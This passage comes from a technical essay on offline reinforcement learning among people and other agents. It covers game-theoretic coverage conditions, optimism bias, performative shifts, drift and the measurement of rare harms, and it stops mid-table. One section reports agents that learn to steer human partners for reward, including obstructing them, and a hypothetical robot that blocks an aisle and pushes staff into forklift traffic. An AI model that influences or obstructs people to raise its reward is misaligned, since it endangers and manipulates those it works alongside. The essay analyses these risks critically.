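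Supporters of interaction can answer that practice with an imperfect model is still better than none, as it was in Carroll and colleagues' trial, and that designers can correct the model as they go. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording people with the current version of the agent and retraining the simulated person on those games. Real reactions would then replace the model's predictions where the agent had begun to exploit them. But this is no longer offline learning, because people have to work alongside an agent whose faults nobody has yet found. In Overcooked, the risk is a few lost soups. A warehouse operator would have to make those sessions safe by means that do not depend on the learned policy, such as a low speed limit and a separation distance, and people may react differently to a robot that moves slowly and keeps its distance.

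## Do the records show how others respond to new behaviour?

A log of warehouse traffic shows how people and other robots responded to the old policy, but the results of a new policy may depend on responses that the log does not contain. Missing responses are harder to notice than missing actions. For example, a log can contain thousands of cases in which a robot crossed another robot's path at full speed, but none in which the other robot failed to brake.

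The clearest results concern *zero-sum games*, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Few partners in a warehouse or on a road are opponents in this sense, but these games show what an agent would need to know to be safe against every possible response.

### What the log must contain

Two strategies form an *equilibrium* if neither player can do better by switching while the other's strategy stays the same. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees the player an average reward of at least the value of the equilibrium, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee is useful for an agent that can't be sure of the others' intentions.

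Cui and Du (2022) prove in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that, to find an equilibrium of such a game, a learner needs records of each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of the other. They call this condition *unilateral concentration*. Records of the equilibrium alone are not enough, although a single agent that uses pessimism needs only records that cover a good policy. Suppose the game lasts one move, each player has ten actions, and at the equilibrium each player always takes one particular action. The equilibrium is then one of 100 joint actions, and the condition requires records of 19. In a longer game, it also requires records of every situation that either player could bring about by deviating from the equilibrium.

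The condition follows from the definition of an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching strategy alone. To confirm an equilibrium, a learner has to compare what each player gets with what that player would get by switching. If the log lacks one of these switches, the learner can't rule out that it would be profitable, and so can't confirm the equilibrium.

When the log meets the condition, an algorithm that is pessimistic on behalf of each player can find an approximate equilibrium. Apart from constants and logarithms, its error is at most

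√( C · S · A · B · H³ / n )

where n is the number of recorded games, H their length, S the number of states, and A and B the numbers of actions. C measures how much rarer the required situations are in the log than in the play that the condition describes. A hundred times as much data reduces the error bound tenfold, but if one required situation is missing, C is infinite and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

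### Two games that no log can tell apart

Cui and Du use two small games to prove that the condition is necessary. The agent chooses a row to get a high reward, and its opponent chooses a column to keep that reward low.

| | Opponent plays b₁ | Opponent plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Agent plays a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 (never recorded) | 0.75 |

In game 1, b₁ is better for the opponent in both rows, so the agent should expect b₁ and play a₁. This equilibrium is worth 0.25. In game 2, a₂ is better for the agent in both columns, and the opponent's best reply is b₂, so the equilibrium is worth 0.75.

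The log contains the other three joint actions in equal numbers, so it includes the equilibrium of whichever game the players are in and lacks only one of the switches needed to confirm it. But the three recorded rewards are the same in both games, so even a million records would not be enough to determine which game the players are in.

Cui and Du measure error as the total the two players could gain by switching strategies, and they show that no method can get this below 0.25 in both games. For example, suppose each player tosses a coin to choose an action. In game 1 the average reward is 0.375, and the opponent could lower it by 0.25, to 0.125, by always playing b₁. In game 2 the average is 0.625, and the agent could raise it by 0.25, to 0.875, by always playing a₂.

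Many offline methods treat the other player as part of the environment and average over its logged actions, which can lead to a bad choice. From the same table, such a learner values a₁ at (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375 and a₂ at 0.75, so it picks a₂. If this is game 1 and the opponent switches to b₁, the learner gets 0.

A penalty on rare actions offers no protection, because a₂ appears in a third of the records. Every recorded use of a₂ earned 0.75, so the statistical test of Zorzi and colleagues would also pass a policy that always plays a₂, given enough records and any required reward below 0.75. The log is missing an opponent's response, and neither method tests for such gaps.

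A learner can instead be pessimistic and assume that the missing joint action gives the lowest possible reward, 0. The worst outcome of a₂ is then 0 and that of a₁ is 0.25, so the learner picks a₁ and secures 0.25 in either game. In game 2 it could have secured 0.75, which is 0.5 more. A single record of the missing joint action would be enough to identify the game, but if the 0 stands for a collision, someone would have to risk the collision to get that record.

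The theorem is about what a method can guarantee across all games, but a particular log may be more informative. Suppose the opponent moves second and the log shows that a₂ earns only 0.2 against b₂. The agent can then rule out a₂ without seeing b₁, because the opponent could always reply with b₂, so a₂ can't guarantee more than 0.2.

### Credit for a partner's cooperation

A learner that averages over recorded responses counts the bad ones, but another family of offline methods can leave them out. The best known of these methods, Decision Transformer, uses the type of neural network behind language models. It learns to predict each recorded action from what came before it and the return that followed in that run. In deployment, the operator specifies a high return, and the model produces the actions that preceded high returns in the log.

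Suppose a car has to merge into traffic. It can wait for a gap, which earns 7, or cut in, which earns 10 if the other driver yields and −100 if the cars crash. In the log, 80 per cent of drivers yielded, so cutting in earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average.

Suppose the log contains 500 runs in which the car cut in and 500 in which it waited. Of the runs in which it cut in, 400 earned a return of 10 and 100 ended in a crash. When the operator asks for a return of 10, the model imitates the 400 successes and cuts in. The crashes have no influence because they earned a different return. The model in effect attributes the other drivers' cooperation to the car. An ordinary value learner would average the returns from all 500 cut-in runs and choose to wait. It would cut in only if at least 97.3 per cent of drivers yielded.

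Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, call this *optimism bias*. They tested it in a simple simulation of one car following another along a straight road. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and otherwise it speeds away. The log came from controllers of varying aggressiveness and included some collisions. When they set Decision Transformer's target to the highest return in the log, it crashed every time the leading car braked. When they set the target to the average return of the best recorded controller, it never crashed, but it drove too cautiously when the road was clear. They found a better target by hand, but it was arbitrary, and an operator with only a log would have no safe way to search for it.

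Their remedy is to train one model of what the agent might do and another of how the rest of the world might respond. Before each action, the agent compares up to 256 combinations of the two and chooses the plan whose worst predicted outcome is best. In the simple simulation, the agent never crashed and scored 78.5, almost the same as the best recorded controller.

The advantage was much smaller in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. In dense traffic in an unfamiliar town, the remedy completed 96.3 per cent of routes, compared with 92.0 per cent for Decision Transformer with the highest target and 95.3 per cent for plain imitation. IQL, a conservative value-learning method, completed 99.0 per cent. On a harder set of routes, the remedy had 1.9 collisions per kilometre. Decision Transformer with the highest target had 1.7, but its results varied widely between training runs. Optimism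 bias clearly caused the crashes in the simple test, but the CARLA results don't show how much it matters in ordinary traffic.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that more data doesn't remove the bias. On the sliding-tile puzzle *2048*, where new tiles appear at random, a model trained to match a requested return won about 60 per cent of games, whether it was trained on 5 per cent of the data or all five million steps. Similarly, if 80 per cent of drivers yield to a car that cuts in, a larger log just contains more runs in which cutting in succeeded.

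### Average and worst recorded responses

Paster and colleagues propose a method, ESPER, that groups runs in which the agent behaved alike, ignoring how chance events turned out. It then relabels each run with the average return of its group. In the merging example, all 500 runs in which the car cut in would get the label −12, and the others would get 7. The car would then wait when asked for a high return.

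ESPER won about 80 per cent of games of *2048*. It was also tested in Connect Four, where a win scored 1 and a loss −1, against an opponent that neglected the right-hand column 20 per cent of the time. ESPER averaged 0.99 and conservative Q-learning averaged 0.61. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to the chosen settings.

An average over recorded responses still depends on which partners were recorded. If 98 per cent of recorded drivers yielded, cutting in averages 7.8, and ESPER's labels would favour it over waiting. But if only 90 per cent of drivers yield in deployment, cutting in averages −1.

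*Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the worst recorded response instead of the average. Its method, ARDT, labels each action with the return that would follow if the opponent chose its most damaging recorded reply, the agent then made its best recorded move, and so on to the end. ARDT learns these labels with an asymmetric error measure. When it estimates a minimum, it penalises an estimate that is too high 99 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles near the lowest recorded value.

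ARDT, ESPER and Decision Transformer were trained on a mixture of weak and strong games of Connect Four. Against an opponent that made the best move 70 per cent of the time and a random move otherwise, ARDT's average score was 0.02, ESPER's was −0.42 and Decision Transformer's was −0.57. Against a perfect opponent, ARDT lost every game.

ARDT can also overvalue an action that sometimes does well by chance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) gives an example in which one action is always worth 8. Under the opponent's best reply, another action earns 5 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1, or 6 on average. The rare 15 can lead ARDT to overvalue this riskier action. The newer method, CART, values it at 6 because it averages over chance before assuming the opponent's best reply. CART had the highest average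 worst-case return across five small artificial games, but the log contained every possible run of each game.

Full coverage matters because these methods consider only responses that appear in the log or that a model has learned from it. Preparing for the worst of these protects the agent from responses that were rare in the log, but not from ones that never occurred in it. In Cui and Du's table, the worst recorded result for a₁ is 0.25 and the worst for a₂ is 0.75. A method that prepares for the worst recorded response therefore picks a₂, as the averaging learner does, and can end up with 0. Likewise, if every recorded driver yielded, the worst recorded result of cutting in is 10, and the method doesn't account for a driver who fails to yield.

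### Looking for low regret

In a large game, no realistic log covers an equilibrium and every deviation from it, so a learner can't verify that it has found one. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) instead looks for strategies that probably have low *regret*. Regret is the most a player could gain by switching strategies, and it is zero at an equilibrium.

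Their method, COffeE-PSRO, adapts a procedure that normally requires a simulator:

- As in MOMA-PPO, several networks learn to simulate the game from the log, and the method deducts a penalty from the training reward where they disagree.
- Each round trains a new strategy against the current mixture of strategies.
- In some practice games, the partner acts at random and the new strategy learns only to avoid disagreement. This favours strategies for which the log also shows what happens when the partner deviates, as the theorem of Cui and Du requires.
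- The method adds the new strategy to the collection and chooses a new mixture, using the networks' most unfavourable estimates of regret. It then begins the next round.

Nguyen and Wellman tested it on a bargaining game. Two players who value items differently take turns proposing how to divide them, and both get nothing if they fail to agree within ten turns. The players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, which makes the game closer to traffic than a zero-sum game is. The table gives the average regret over ten trials. Every column uses the same rule for choosing the final mixture.

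| Recorded games | Recorded players | COffeE-PSRO | Same procedure without caution | Without caution, blended with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Random | 3.98 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
| 500 | Equilibrium strategies | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | Random | 2.12 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| 1,000 | Equilibrium strategies | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 2,000 | Random | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.65 |
| 2,000 | Equilibrium strategies | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.82 |

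COffeE-PSRO had the lowest regret in four of these six comparisons. With only 500 random games, the log contained too little information to show where caution was needed, and simple imitation did slightly better. Raising the penalty for disagreement to 1.5 times its best setting made the method too cautious to find valuable strategies, and regret on the 1,000 random games rose from 2.12 to between 3.4 and 3.8.

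An operator would have trouble repeating this. Nguyen and Wellman measured regret by training opponents in the real game, and they used such measurements to choose the method's settings. They kept those settings for the other logs, but it is unclear whether they would suit a different game. Someone with only a log could run the method without learning how much regret remained. Regret measures what a player could gain by switching strategies, not the harm that switching might cause.

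Imitation did worst when the recorded players were good, with the highest regret on all three logs of equilibrium play. Those logs mixed five equilibria, and outside zero-sum games a mixture of equilibria may not itself be an equilibrium. For example, in the left-right game of Barde and colleagues, players who each imitate an even mixture of the two solutions match only half the time.

The remaining option is to collect better data. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, wanted to limit their use of a simulator. In each round they recorded one set of games under the current strategies and trained every player's next strategy from it. These games often lacked situations needed for the strategy they were looking for. They tried falling back on the old strategy where records were scarce, deliberately disturbing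 play while recording, and occasionally returning to fresh interaction for each player. Deliberate disturbance gave the best balance between accuracy and the amount of data, and adding occasional fresh interaction came close to the accuracy of the full procedure. Disturbing play in this way can be dangerous near people, though it is harmless in a simulator.

### From opponents to partners

How much of this applies to partners who are not opponents depends on who controls them and what they want. Cui and Du note that if a partner's strategy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem. The log then has to cover only a good policy for the agent with that partner. Zorzi and colleagues assume stationarity, which removes the need for records of every possible response.

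If one operator controls all the robots and they share a reward, the team effectively acts as a single agent choosing joint actions. If both players in the table want a high reward, a pessimistic team picks a₂ and b₂ and gets 0.75. It may miss the reward of 1 available in game 2, but no one will switch to b₁ against the team's interest, so the missing record poses no danger.

A pedestrian or another company's robot falls between these cases. The operator controls neither, but both also try to avoid collisions. In game 1 the opponent has a reason to play b₁, because it gains what the agent loses. A driver who refuses to yield to a merging car risks a crash too, and so has a reason to yield. Preparing for every physically possible response, however unlikely, would bring back the freezing robot problem. But the driver's interest in avoiding a crash protects the agent only if the driver notices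 the danger in time and can still brake. The log should therefore cover what partners are likely to do in response to the new behaviour, including their mistakes. That is less coverage than Cui and Du require for opponents, but their theorem doesn't determine how much less.

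## Do people and other agents keep behaving as recorded?

Even a log that contains every likely response describes partners as they were at the time of recording. The statistical test of Zorzi and colleagues needs them to stay that way, and the importance weight shows why. For each recorded moment, the full weight is

(agent's new probability / agent's old probability) × (partners' probability in deployment / partners' probability in the log)

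The second fraction equals 1 only if the partners' choices don't depend on the learned agent's policy (*independence*) and the partners' policy stays as recorded (*stationarity*). If either assumption fails, nobody can calculate the fraction from the log, because its numerator depends on the partners' future behaviour. The doubly robust estimate doesn't help, because it corrects its model with outcomes of the partners' past behaviour. The experiments by Zorzi and colleagues could not reveal this problem because they kept the partners fixed.

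### Reacting and changing

Partners can react to the agent without violating independence. A driver who sees a car slow down and pulls out ahead of it is responding to the car's speed, which is part of the state, and a log can contain thousands of such reactions. But if the driver learns that this kind of car always gives way and starts pulling out before it slows, the driver's policy has changed, and a log from before those cars arrived can't contain the new behaviour.

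Suppose an automated car meets other drivers at a junction without signals. If a driver pushes in, the chance of a conflict (say, an emergency stop) is 2 per cent when the car yields and 20 per cent when it doesn't. If the driver waits, there is no conflict. In the logged meetings, cars using the old policy yielded half the time, and drivers pushed in 10 per cent of the time. Under the new policy, the car always yields.

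| Share of meetings where the driver pushes in | Conflicts per 1,000 meetings, car always yields | Conflicts per 1,000 meetings, car yields half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (in the log) | 2 | 11 |
| 25% | 5 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 55 |
| 80% | 16 | 88 |

The log covers only the first row, where the new policy cuts conflicts from 11 to 2. With enough data, the new policy will pass a test against a limit of 5. But suppose drivers then learn that the car always yields, and begin to push in at 80 per cent of meetings instead of the recorded 10 per cent. Each recorded push should then count 0.8/0.1 = 8 times. The true rate is 16, eight times the predicted 2 and worse than under the old policy. More data from the old period would only make the operator more confident in the wrong figure.

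A designer could add each driver's past encounters to the state, so that this kind of learning could be modeled as a reaction to the state. The log would then have to include drivers who had often met an always-yielding car, but it includes none.

Changes in partners' behavior can also help, as may have happened when people in Carroll and colleagues' kitchen trial got used to the agents' habits. But a log recorded before deployment doesn't show whether partners will change for better or worse.

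### Environments that respond to the policy

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give a general theory of this problem. One of their examples is a self-driving car that changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave. In their model, deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π), with its own rewards and its own probabilities for what happens next. If V(π, M) is the return of π in environment M, two notions of a good policy come apart:

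- A policy is *performatively stable* if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π)) for every other policy π′. It is the best choice in the environment it has produced.
- A policy is *performatively optimal* if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π′)) for every π′. It does best once each policy has had its own effect on the environment.

Always yielding at the junction is stable, because with drivers who push in 80 per cent of the time it causes 16 conflicts, while yielding half the time would cause 88. An operator who retrains on new data compares policies only for these drivers, and so keeps yielding. But always yielding isn't optimal, because the old policy caused only 11 conflicts with the more hesitant drivers it produced. The optimal policy may still be unacceptable, since few operators would want a car that refuses to yield just to keep drivers wary.

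Mandal and colleagues study a learner that retrains after every deployment. Each round is an offline problem, with the last deployed policy as the behaviour policy. They prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment and training includes a strong enough penalty on concentrating on a few states and actions.

That condition is strict. For 100 states, a discount of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.001 for both rewards and transitions, the theorem requires a penalty strength of about 60 million. If rewards are at most 1, the total return can't exceed 10, so a learner with that penalty would almost ignore the reward. Much weaker penalties were enough in the paper's small simulation, where a learner steered towards a goal and simulated followers could overrule its moves by giving up some reward. Retraining settled down when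 the followers responded gradually to each new policy, but not when they responded very sharply.

Repeated retraining can fail to settle on a stable policy. Suppose a warehouse robot can use aisle A or B, and staff crowd into whichever aisle it uses more. A trip takes 3 minutes in the crowded aisle and 2 in the empty one. After each round of retraining, the robot switches to the empty aisle, the staff follow, and its trips take 3 minutes again. The operator could instead toss a coin each day to choose between a policy that uses A on 51 per cent of trips and one that uses B on 51 per cent. The average trip would then take 2.51 minutes. If the pattern of crowding stayed the same, always using one aisle would average 2.5 minutes, a saving of only 0.01 minutes per trip.

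Mandal (2026) proves in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that such a mixture of policies can always reach *local* stability, even if the environment responds abruptly. Local stability means roughly that no change in the choices made at each state would bring a gain on average, if the agent kept visiting states as often as it does now. The mixture cannot always reach *global* stability, which means that no other complete policy would do better in the environments that the mixture produces.

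His counterexample is a chain of stages with two actions, one of which is safe at every stage of a given run. The environment sets the safe action to whichever is worse for the deployed policy. Suppose there are ten stages and the wrong action ends the run 20 per cent of the time. An agent that chooses about evenly survives each stage with probability 0.9 and the whole chain with probability 0.35. If each action is the safe one in half the recorded runs, always taking the first action appears to give a survival rate of 55 per cent, the average of 100 and 11. An evaluation that assumes stationarity would therefore make this change look like an improvement, but once the agent always takes the first action, the environment makes the second one safe and survival falls to 11 per cent.

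Mandal obtains a guarantee of near-global stability when the environment's response stays within a known range, even if it changes abruptly within that range. The guarantee is loose over long tasks. If the next-state probabilities can shift by a total of 0.01 and the discount is 0.9, the remaining gap can be as large as 9, when the highest possible return is 10. For several learning agents, local stability again needs no assumptions, but his global guarantee covers only games in which a single shared function tracks every player's gains. The work is purely theoretical. Stability also does not measure harm, since always yielding is stable and still results in 16 conflicts per 1,000 meetings.

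*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for aiming for stable policies, which can be suboptimal, and seeks the optimal policy instead. Mandal notes that existing guarantees of this kind need extra conditions on the problem.

Drivers also take time to learn. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) model this in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* by letting the environment depend on its own past as well as on the deployed policy. Suppose that each week the share of drivers who push in moves a tenth of the way from its present level towards 80 per cent. After two weeks the share is 23 per cent and the conflict rate is 4.7, still within the limit of 5, so the car would pass a two-week trial on real roads. After ten weeks the conflict rate is above the old policy's 11.

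### Testing a policy under drift

Partners may also change for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as new staff or a new season. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) extends the Seldonian test to this kind of drift. The method uses importance sampling to estimate the return a candidate policy would have achieved in each past episode, then fits a trend to these estimates to forecast returns in the next episodes. As in the diabetes example, it compares the candidate's lower bound with the current policy's upper bound, but here the bounds are on forecast returns.

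Suppose a policy's estimated conflict rates over four months are 2, 3, 4 and 5 per 1,000, and the limit is 5. The average is 3.5, so the policy passes a test that assumes stationarity. If the trend continues, the rate will be 6 next month, so the policy fails a test based on the forecast.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method's policy did worse than the existing one. The target was at most 5 per cent.

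| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with a safety test | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that ignores drift | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that ignores drift did worst when the drift was slow, because the estimates were still precise enough for it to approve a new policy on out-of-date evidence. When drift is fast, the estimates are so noisy that the test rarely approves a new policy, and the old one stays in place. In a second simulation, of diabetes patients whose sensitivity to insulin varied, the forecasting method also kept its failure rate near the target.

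A common shortcut is to use only recent data. In the example above, an average over the last two months gives 4.5, whether the operator wants a prediction for next month or next year. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) finds that such methods are badly biased when predicting the distant future.

Chandak and colleagues limit their method to smooth changes that the agent's past actions do not cause, so it doesn't cover drivers who learn to exploit a yielding car. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) takes up that harder case. In its example, a robot gets a reward of 8 a day for walking or 10 for running, but running wears out its motors and lowers both rewards later. A method that attributes the wear to outside causes will choose running every day, because running gives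 the higher reward on any given day. If each day of running cuts both rewards by 2 per cent, then after 12 days of running the reward for running is less than the 8 the robot would still get for walking if it had never run.

Estimates from the log can also be wrong in the other direction. If the recorded robot mostly ran, the estimated reward for walking declines over time, even though walking would not have caused the decline. Chandak and colleagues' method therefore estimates both what the new policy would have earned in each past episode and how its later performance would have changed if the robot had been following it. These estimates are useful only if the way things change stays the same. At the junction, drivers who meet yielding cars must grow bolder in future at the same rate as in the past, and the log must include enough yielding to estimate that rate. Chandak and colleagues note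 that useful prediction may be impossible if changes can be arbitrary.

### Agents that change what people do

In the junction example, the car influences drivers by accident. A learned agent can also influence people because doing so increases its reward. Hong and colleagues set out to show that an agent can learn such influence offline, from recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*.

For their first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps under the usual rules. In five more games, one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients to counters, without the other player knowing. The researchers then changed the rewards in the data to create new tasks. A soup was worth double in one kitchen if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. They trained the agent with ordinary conservative Q-learning.

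Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games of 400 steps for each combination of kitchen and method. The offline agent earned more than agents that imitated all the recordings or only the ten best. It also beat an agent that had practised in a simulator with a population of artificial partners. In one game it put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The person then dropped an onion and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in the recordings had passed a plate this way.

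This result can occur without people changing their policy. A person who picks up a nearby plate is reacting to something visible. The log contains such reactions, and the agent learned to create the situation that triggers them.

In the second experiment, Hong and colleagues sought a more lasting effect. They used two other kitchens, where players can block each other's way, and tomato soups again counted double. In each kitchen they recorded 20 games in which only one player knew about the bonus, so that this player would try to influence the other. A network learned to estimate the partner's current strategy from their recent moves, and the agent used this estimate to choose its actions. The agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions, and to stop once the partner turned to the tomatoes. With the same ten testers and again 30 games per condition, it did much better than an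 agent trained with ordinary offline learning, and noticeably better than one that received the same history without a separate estimate of strategy.

To check whether the agent was influencing people, they paired every agent with a scripted partner that fetched onions whatever happened. All the methods then did about equally well, which suggests that the advantage came from changes in what people did. They also report that teams earned far more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because every game starts with no soup cooking and people get better with practice. Ten testers is also a small group, even if each plays many games.

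The strategy change in these games happened within minutes, and the recordings contained attempts to cause it. Neither experiment shows that an agent can predict how people will treat it after months of working together.

### Coaching or unrequested influence

These results can be read as encouraging, because people often overlook a better way to share the work and an agent can help them find it without giving orders, for example by putting a plate within reach. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents could act as implicit coaches when they have information that people lack.

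The other reading is that the agent treats a person's behaviour as something else to control. Its training does not distinguish a helpful nudge from an obstruction if both raise the reward. In a warehouse, a robot might learn that stopping across an aisle sends staff round by another route and speeds up its deliveries. If that route crosses forklift traffic and the reward depends only on packages delivered, the robot earns more reward while making people less safe. Pessimism might not prevent this, because every part of the behaviour may be common in the log. The operator would need a constraint function that measures obstruction.

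Hong and colleagues similarly warn that although influence can help people, an agent with the wrong objective or a mistaken view of the situation can make them perform worse. For example, they blame wasted time and polarisation on recommender systems that influence users while pursuing the wrong objective. They say a crucial next step is to enable agents to estimate their own uncertainty properly.

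They also name dialogue as a more realistic setting for further tests. The risks are greater in conversation because an agent can change what a person believes as well as which object is nearest. Tests with simulated users can't show whether these conversations change real people's habits or opinions.

### Partners who look for weaknesses

Some people will test a machine on purpose, whether for fun, to get through a junction sooner or to steal a package. If its policy no longer learns, they can keep trying against the same behaviour indefinitely. Suppose a car has a conflict in one of every 10,000 ordinary meetings, always in the same unusual situation. Once people learn to cause that conflict at will, the logged average is a poor guide to the actual rate. If such people account for 1 per cent of meetings, the rate rises to about 101 per 10,000.

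In a two-player version of Mandal's chain, an opponent chooses which action is safe, and an agent that always takes the same action does far worse than one that chooses at random. The agent's weakness is therefore partly that it is predictable, but deliberate randomness is hard to accept in a machine that moves among people.

The evidence from agents trained offline comes from games. Nguyen and Wellman's bargaining agents and Tang, Marques and colleagues' Connect Four agent all remained exploitable despite their caution. These results don't show how quickly a hostile person would find a weakness in a vehicle or a hospital robot.

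### Monitoring, retraining and robust training

Operators can monitor whether people's behaviour changes. At the junction, bolder driving is much easier to detect than extra conflicts. If the car has 200 meetings a week, then at the rate in the log, drivers would push in about 20 times. An alarm set at 33 pushes would sound in about three weeks out of a thousand if their behaviour had not changed. After one week of learning, drivers push in at 17 per cent of meetings, or 34 times in 200, so the alarm is more likely than not to sound. The expected number of conflicts in those meetings rises only from 0.4 to 0.7, which is too small a change to notice.

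Going back to the old policy when the alarm sounds may be unsafe, because that policy was safe with drivers as they behaved earlier. After three weeks, 29 per cent of drivers push in. The old policy, which yields half the time, would then cause 32 conflicts per 1,000 meetings, compared with about 6 for the car that always yields. The rate would fall only as drivers became wary again. Chandak and colleagues' 2020 method also keeps a known safe policy in place whenever a candidate fails, but it allows for part of this problem by forecasting the safe policy's performance too, instead of treating it as known. A lower speed limit may be a better emergency measure, because it makes each push less dangerous whatever drivers have learned.

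Retraining on fresh data updates what the agent has learned about its partners, and Rank and colleagues propose a method that combines data from several deployments. However, a car that always yields collects no records of not yielding, so its new log contains no evidence of what would happen under any other policy. For the same reason, Mandal and colleagues require an overlap between the deployed policy and the best one. Each new policy may also change the partners' behavior again. Hostile partners can influence the data as well, and Mandal and colleagues mention work on retraining with corrupted feedback.

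A third option is to prepare for many types of partner before deployment. Training with varied artificial partners helped in Zhang and colleagues' kitchen trial. Zorzi and colleagues cite two recent studies of ad hoc teamwork that offer robustness or worst-case guarantees, but neither works offline. For the junction, a robust test would use the worst row of the table, 16 conflicts, instead of the 2 predicted from the log. It would also rank always yielding above the old policy in every row, without accounting for the fact that the choice of policy determines which row applies.

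Still, the table shows that always yielding meets the limit of 5 as long as drivers push in at no more than 25 per cent of meetings. The operator can state that figure with the test result, ask before deployment whether drivers are likely to exceed it, and count how often they push in afterwards. This works because the example has one kind of partner with one habit that matters. On a hospital ward, someone would first have to work out which habits to count.

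## Can harm be measured from the records?

Even if the log contains every likely response and partners keep behaving as they did in it, the operator still has to estimate from the log how much harm a policy causes. Every guarantee described so far depends on that estimate. Serious harm is usually rare, so a log may contain very little of it.

### Rare events

Take a log of n independent crossings without a collision. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of such a clean log is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

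(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 crossings without a collision, the operator can claim only that the collision rate is below 3 in 10,000. Showing that the system meets the earlier requirement of fewer than one collision per 10,000 crossings takes 30,000 crossings without a collision. If one collision occurs, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the total number of crossings, and the operator needs about 47,000 crossings.

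Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). With a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the official US rate for 2024, the distance is 250 million miles.

An offline log is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because it records the old policy's behaviour. The candidate in the earlier importance sampling example creeps forward more often than the old policy did. For that candidate, 10,000 reweighted runs, each with ten crossings, carry roughly as much information as 400 runs of the candidate itself. For a log with no recorded harm, the upper bound on harmful runs therefore rises from 0.03 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

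The crossings may not be independent either. If they come from 100 shifts, and a dirty sensor affects every crossing in a shift, the log provides closer to 100 independent trials than 10,000.

### Simulation and near misses

A simulator can produce any number of crossings, but it is most useful when combined with the log to estimate the collision rate without waiting for a real collision. If people step out in front of the robot at one logged crossing in 1,000, and the robot hits them in 2 per cent of simulated cases, the estimated rate is 2 collisions per 100,000 crossings.

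Measuring harm in a simulator assumes that the simulator includes every important kind of failure. If it omits a fault that causes a collision in one of every 10,000 real crossings, a billion simulated crossings won't reveal that fault. Simulators trained on one walking robot's records had this problem because the records contained no falls.

Near misses are more common than collisions and appear in ordinary logs. Suppose a robot's old policy led to one collision for every 500 passes closer than half a metre. At the same ratio, a new policy with 20 such passes per 10,000 crossings would have about 4 collisions per million crossings. But the ratio may differ under the new policy. If a faster policy had only 10 close passes per 10,000 crossings but one in 50 ended in a collision, it would have 20 collisions per million, five times as many despite half the near misses. The operator would need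 to observe collisions to discover that the ratio had changed.

### Good averages and harmed individuals

A policy can also meet a limit on average harm by concentrating the harm on fewer people. Suppose the old robot had 10 collisions per 10,000 crossings, whether people were standing or crouching at low shelves. The new one has 4 per 10,000 with standing people and 20 per 10,000 with crouching people. If 5 per cent of crossings involve someone crouching, the average falls to 4.8, although the risk to those people has doubled. An operator who thinks of this can test the groups separately, but needs about 20 times as many crossings to measure the smaller group's risk as precisely as the average.

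*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) considers harm to individuals, using four invented patients who receive surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in four of the eight decisions the patient would have done better on medication. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and halves the share of harmful decisions.

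An action causes *counterfactual harm* if the outcome is worse than it would have been under a chosen reference action. For patients in the same recorded state, the harm rate is

Pr( Y(a) < Y(a′) )

where Y(a) is a patient's outcome under action a and a′ is the reference. Nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same patient. The records can show how each outcome varies across patients, but not whether the patients who do well on surgery are also those who would do well on medication. Li, Wu and Shi therefore assume a correlation ρ between the two outcomes.

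Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and average 5 after surgery and 4 after medication.

| Assumed correlation ρ | Share of patients whom surgery harms |
|---|---|
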